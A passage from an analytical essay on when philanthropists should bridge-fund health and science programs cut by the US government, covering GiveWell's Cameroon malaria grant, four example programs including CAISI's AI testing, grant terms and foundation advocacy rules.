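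Bridge funding could also make restoration less likely by excusing the cut. If it lowers the chance of restoration by 4 percentage points and the other inputs stay the same, the bridge breaks even, and a larger drop makes it a bad grant. Most of the savings on rebuilding would go to the government, so a donor who values public savings half as much as its own money would put the bridge's value at $0.4 million.

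The chance that government funding will resume is very hard to estimate. In Cameroon, GiveWell saw a "moderate to low probability" that American funding would resume during the campaign, and the funding resumed about four months later. Donors should probably test a range of probabilities and be wary of bridge funding that is worthwhile only under optimistic ones.

### Applying the tests to four programs

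The table gives rough judgments for four kinds of program.

| Program | Risk of losing capacity | Can a donor buy it? | Other possible payers | Most sensible grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign laboratory network | High once technicians leave | Mostly, if the health ministry agrees | The ministry, or the State Department under a new agreement | A short bridge for selected laboratories |
| Pandemic vaccine trial | Moderate, since the company keeps its design and data | Yes | The company, CEPI or another government | One trial, in return for access to doses |
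| CDC unit whose staff the government dismissed | High | No | Congress, which has kept CDC's budget nearly level | Jobs for the experts elsewhere, and copies of the data |
| CAISI | Low so far | The tests, but not the center's freedom to publish | Congress and the administration | Independent public tests, and advocacy |

The foreign laboratory network is the best candidate for bridge funding. Many of the laboratories can't last more than a few months without outside money, and the administration has eventually released much of its outbreak money. The donor should ask the health ministry what its agreement with the United States covers. The donor should avoid adding cash to the ministry's budget, since research on health aid suggests that governments often respond by spending less of their own money. Paying a nonprofit to transport samples and train technicians is probably safer.

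The laboratory is hardest to justify when compared with other grants. GiveWell estimated that the Cameroon campaign would save a life for about $2,954. To match that cost per life, the hypothetical $1 million laboratory that prevents 5,000 deaths when it catches a major outbreak would need about a 7 percent chance each year of catching one. Laboratories near frequent Ebola outbreaks might reach that level, but many others would not. A donor should therefore choose laboratories individually, and the WHO Foundation's appeal for 20 priority laboratories is a sensible model.

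Health officials rejected mRNA technology on principle, so public money for the vaccine trial is unlikely to return under this administration, and a grant wouldn't really be bridge funding. The trial has to justify its whole cost, and it may, because the results of a completed trial remain useful for years. Wellcome, the British health research foundation, warned that the loss of American mRNA funding could affect the whole world. Its chief executive, John-Arne Røttingen, told Science|Business that Wellcome could not fill all the immediate gaps but might adapt its long-term spending.

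The main displacement risk in a vaccine trial is that the donor pays for work the company would have funded itself. A donor can ask to see what the company plans to do without the grant, and should get something for the public in return, as CEPI did when Moderna promised to reserve doses for poorer countries. The donor should also know who will pay to manufacture the vaccine, because a vaccine can be licensed without being produced.

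Donors usually can't restore a CDC unit, such as a laboratory group that identifies rare pathogens. If the government dismissed its scientists while Congress kept the money, a gift can't put them back in their jobs. Donors can still watch for signs that CDC will rebuild the unit. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* continues a requirement that agencies send Congress a spending plan within 45 days after the bill becomes law. The plan should show how much CDC intends to give each program for which Congress set an amount. If CDC intends to rebuild the unit, a donor might support its former scientists at a university or state health department for a few months. If it doesn't, those university or state jobs need to be worth funding for their own sake.

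CAISI fails for a different reason. It has mainly lost the freedom to publish, which a gift can't restore. A single donor could also cover its whole budget, so displacement could be severe. NIST is also still building public testing tools. In July 2026 it announced the AI Technology Evaluation, which will provide exclusive data for grading models in selected areas (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). A donor should check what that program will publish before paying a private group for the same tests.

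The better grant funds public tests that CAISI has mostly stopped reporting, such as evaluations of Chinese models that anyone can download. Donors who already support AI safety can compare this grant with their others in the field without treating it as an emergency. Some officials will probably cite private tests as a reason not to pay for public ones. An evaluator can make that argument harder to use by stating prominently which dangers it can't test without classified data.

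### Terms that keep a rescue temporary

The funding of Cameroon's malaria campaign is the best model for a bridge agreement. GiveWell's *Jhpiego — Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention Implementation in Cameroon (May 2025)* (2025) describes a grant paid monthly to Jhpiego, a health nonprofit. Before each payment, Jhpiego had to confirm that no other money was available, and it would return unspent funds if the US government resumed paying. GiveWell kept the organizations that USAID had used where possible, so that the government could easily take over again. It also told US officials that its funding was only a backstop. The Rapid Response Fund, which Founders Pledge helped run, added $600,000 while Jhpiego waited for the government.

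When American money returned in September 2025, GiveWell had paid out $1.8 million toward a campaign budgeted at $3.6 million. GiveWell had assumed that its grant would displace no other funding, partly because it would get unspent money back. That assumption is somewhat too generous, because a refund doesn't cover money already spent, and officials may feel less urgency to restore funding while someone else is paying. GiveWell also saw a risk that the government would expect philanthropy to cover other cuts the next year, but thought it worth taking because the gap was so small compared with total American aid.

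A year is a reasonable length for many bridge grants because it gives Congress time to complete a normal budget cycle. Devex's *How ex-USAID staffers turned crisis into action and mobilized $110M* reports that PRO's first projects received enough for 12 months. But an end date persuades officials only if they believe the donor will stop. The donor can make this more credible by setting aside part of the grant at the outset for closing the program, including severance pay and storage for samples. This gives staff some protection and the donor less reason to extend the grant at the last minute.

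Matching conditions work best with a government that wants to keep a program but has little money. Suppose a donor gives $1 for every $2 that a health ministry spends on its laboratories. If the ministry cuts its contribution by $4 million, the laboratories also lose $2 million from the donor, which makes the cut more painful. The donor can then shift more of the cost to the ministry each year. Matching is a poor way to rescue a program from a hostile government, because if the government pays nothing, the donor pays nothing either.

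Donors' public statements should be specific, because saying "philanthropy can't replace government" tells legislators very little. For example, a donor supporting 20 laboratories in a network of 760 could name the ones it left out and later report which had closed. This would make it harder for officials to claim that private money had solved the problem, and it would give researchers a record for comparing the funded laboratories with the others.

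Some grants preserve a program's expertise without funding the whole program. PRO is an example, since former USAID staff ran its search for projects worth saving. A donor could also hire a few former CDC trainers to support African laboratories, or pay them to write down procedures that only they know. These grants are unlikely to make a cut seem acceptable, because a few trainers clearly can't replace a federal program.

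Saving data is often cheaper still. GiveWell's researchers reported in December 2025 that the government had not released that year's data from its main HIV program, which it used to publish every quarter. They had also heard of countries losing access to their own health data systems during the stop-work order. A foundation can pay to copy public datasets and maintain a ministry's servers, as long as the ministry controls access to patient records. The foundation can't reconstruct figures that clinics never collected, so it may also need to pay for basic recordkeeping while services are interrupted.

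### Paying for advocacy

For a large program, advocacy can be a better use of money than backfilling. Congress cut the health security account by about $84 million for fiscal 2026. If a donor valued restored public money as much as its own, a $1 million campaign would break even if it raised the chance of reversing that cut by 1.2 percentage points (1 ÷ 84). That seems possible, but many groups already lobby for global health money, and nobody can reliably measure such a small change. Advocacy also doesn't directly help a laboratory that closes before Congress votes.

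In Alliance Magazine's *Philanthropy’s changing role one year after the fall of USAID*, Kathleen Mogelgaard and Joseph Speidel of the Population Institute, which campaigns for family planning, call for private money as a short-term bridge and for research, legal advocacy and coalitions to win lasting support. A vote in Congress may not be enough to secure that support. Congress appropriated more than $600 million for international family planning in 2026, but they say that commitment exists only on paper, because the administration has excluded family planning from its agreements with other countries.

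American tax law lets private foundations do more advocacy than many of them do. A foundation that pays for lobbying on legislation, including a spending bill, owes a 20 percent tax on the money. But it can give general support to a public charity that lobbies, as long as it does not earmark the grant for lobbying. It can also fund a specific project, up to the amount budgeted for work other than lobbying. If a charity plans a $1 million campaign for the year with $200,000 of lobbying, any one foundation can give it up to $800,000 that year. Foundations can also publish nonpartisan research on a bill and give technical advice to a committee that asks for it in writing. An individual donor can pay for lobbying directly but gets no charitable deduction.

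These limits apply to influencing legislation. Urging the White House budget office to release money Congress has already appropriated generally doesn't count as lobbying under the tax rules, and neither does paying for a lawsuit. A foundation can therefore fund a campaign against an impoundment while its bridge grant keeps the laboratory's technicians employed.
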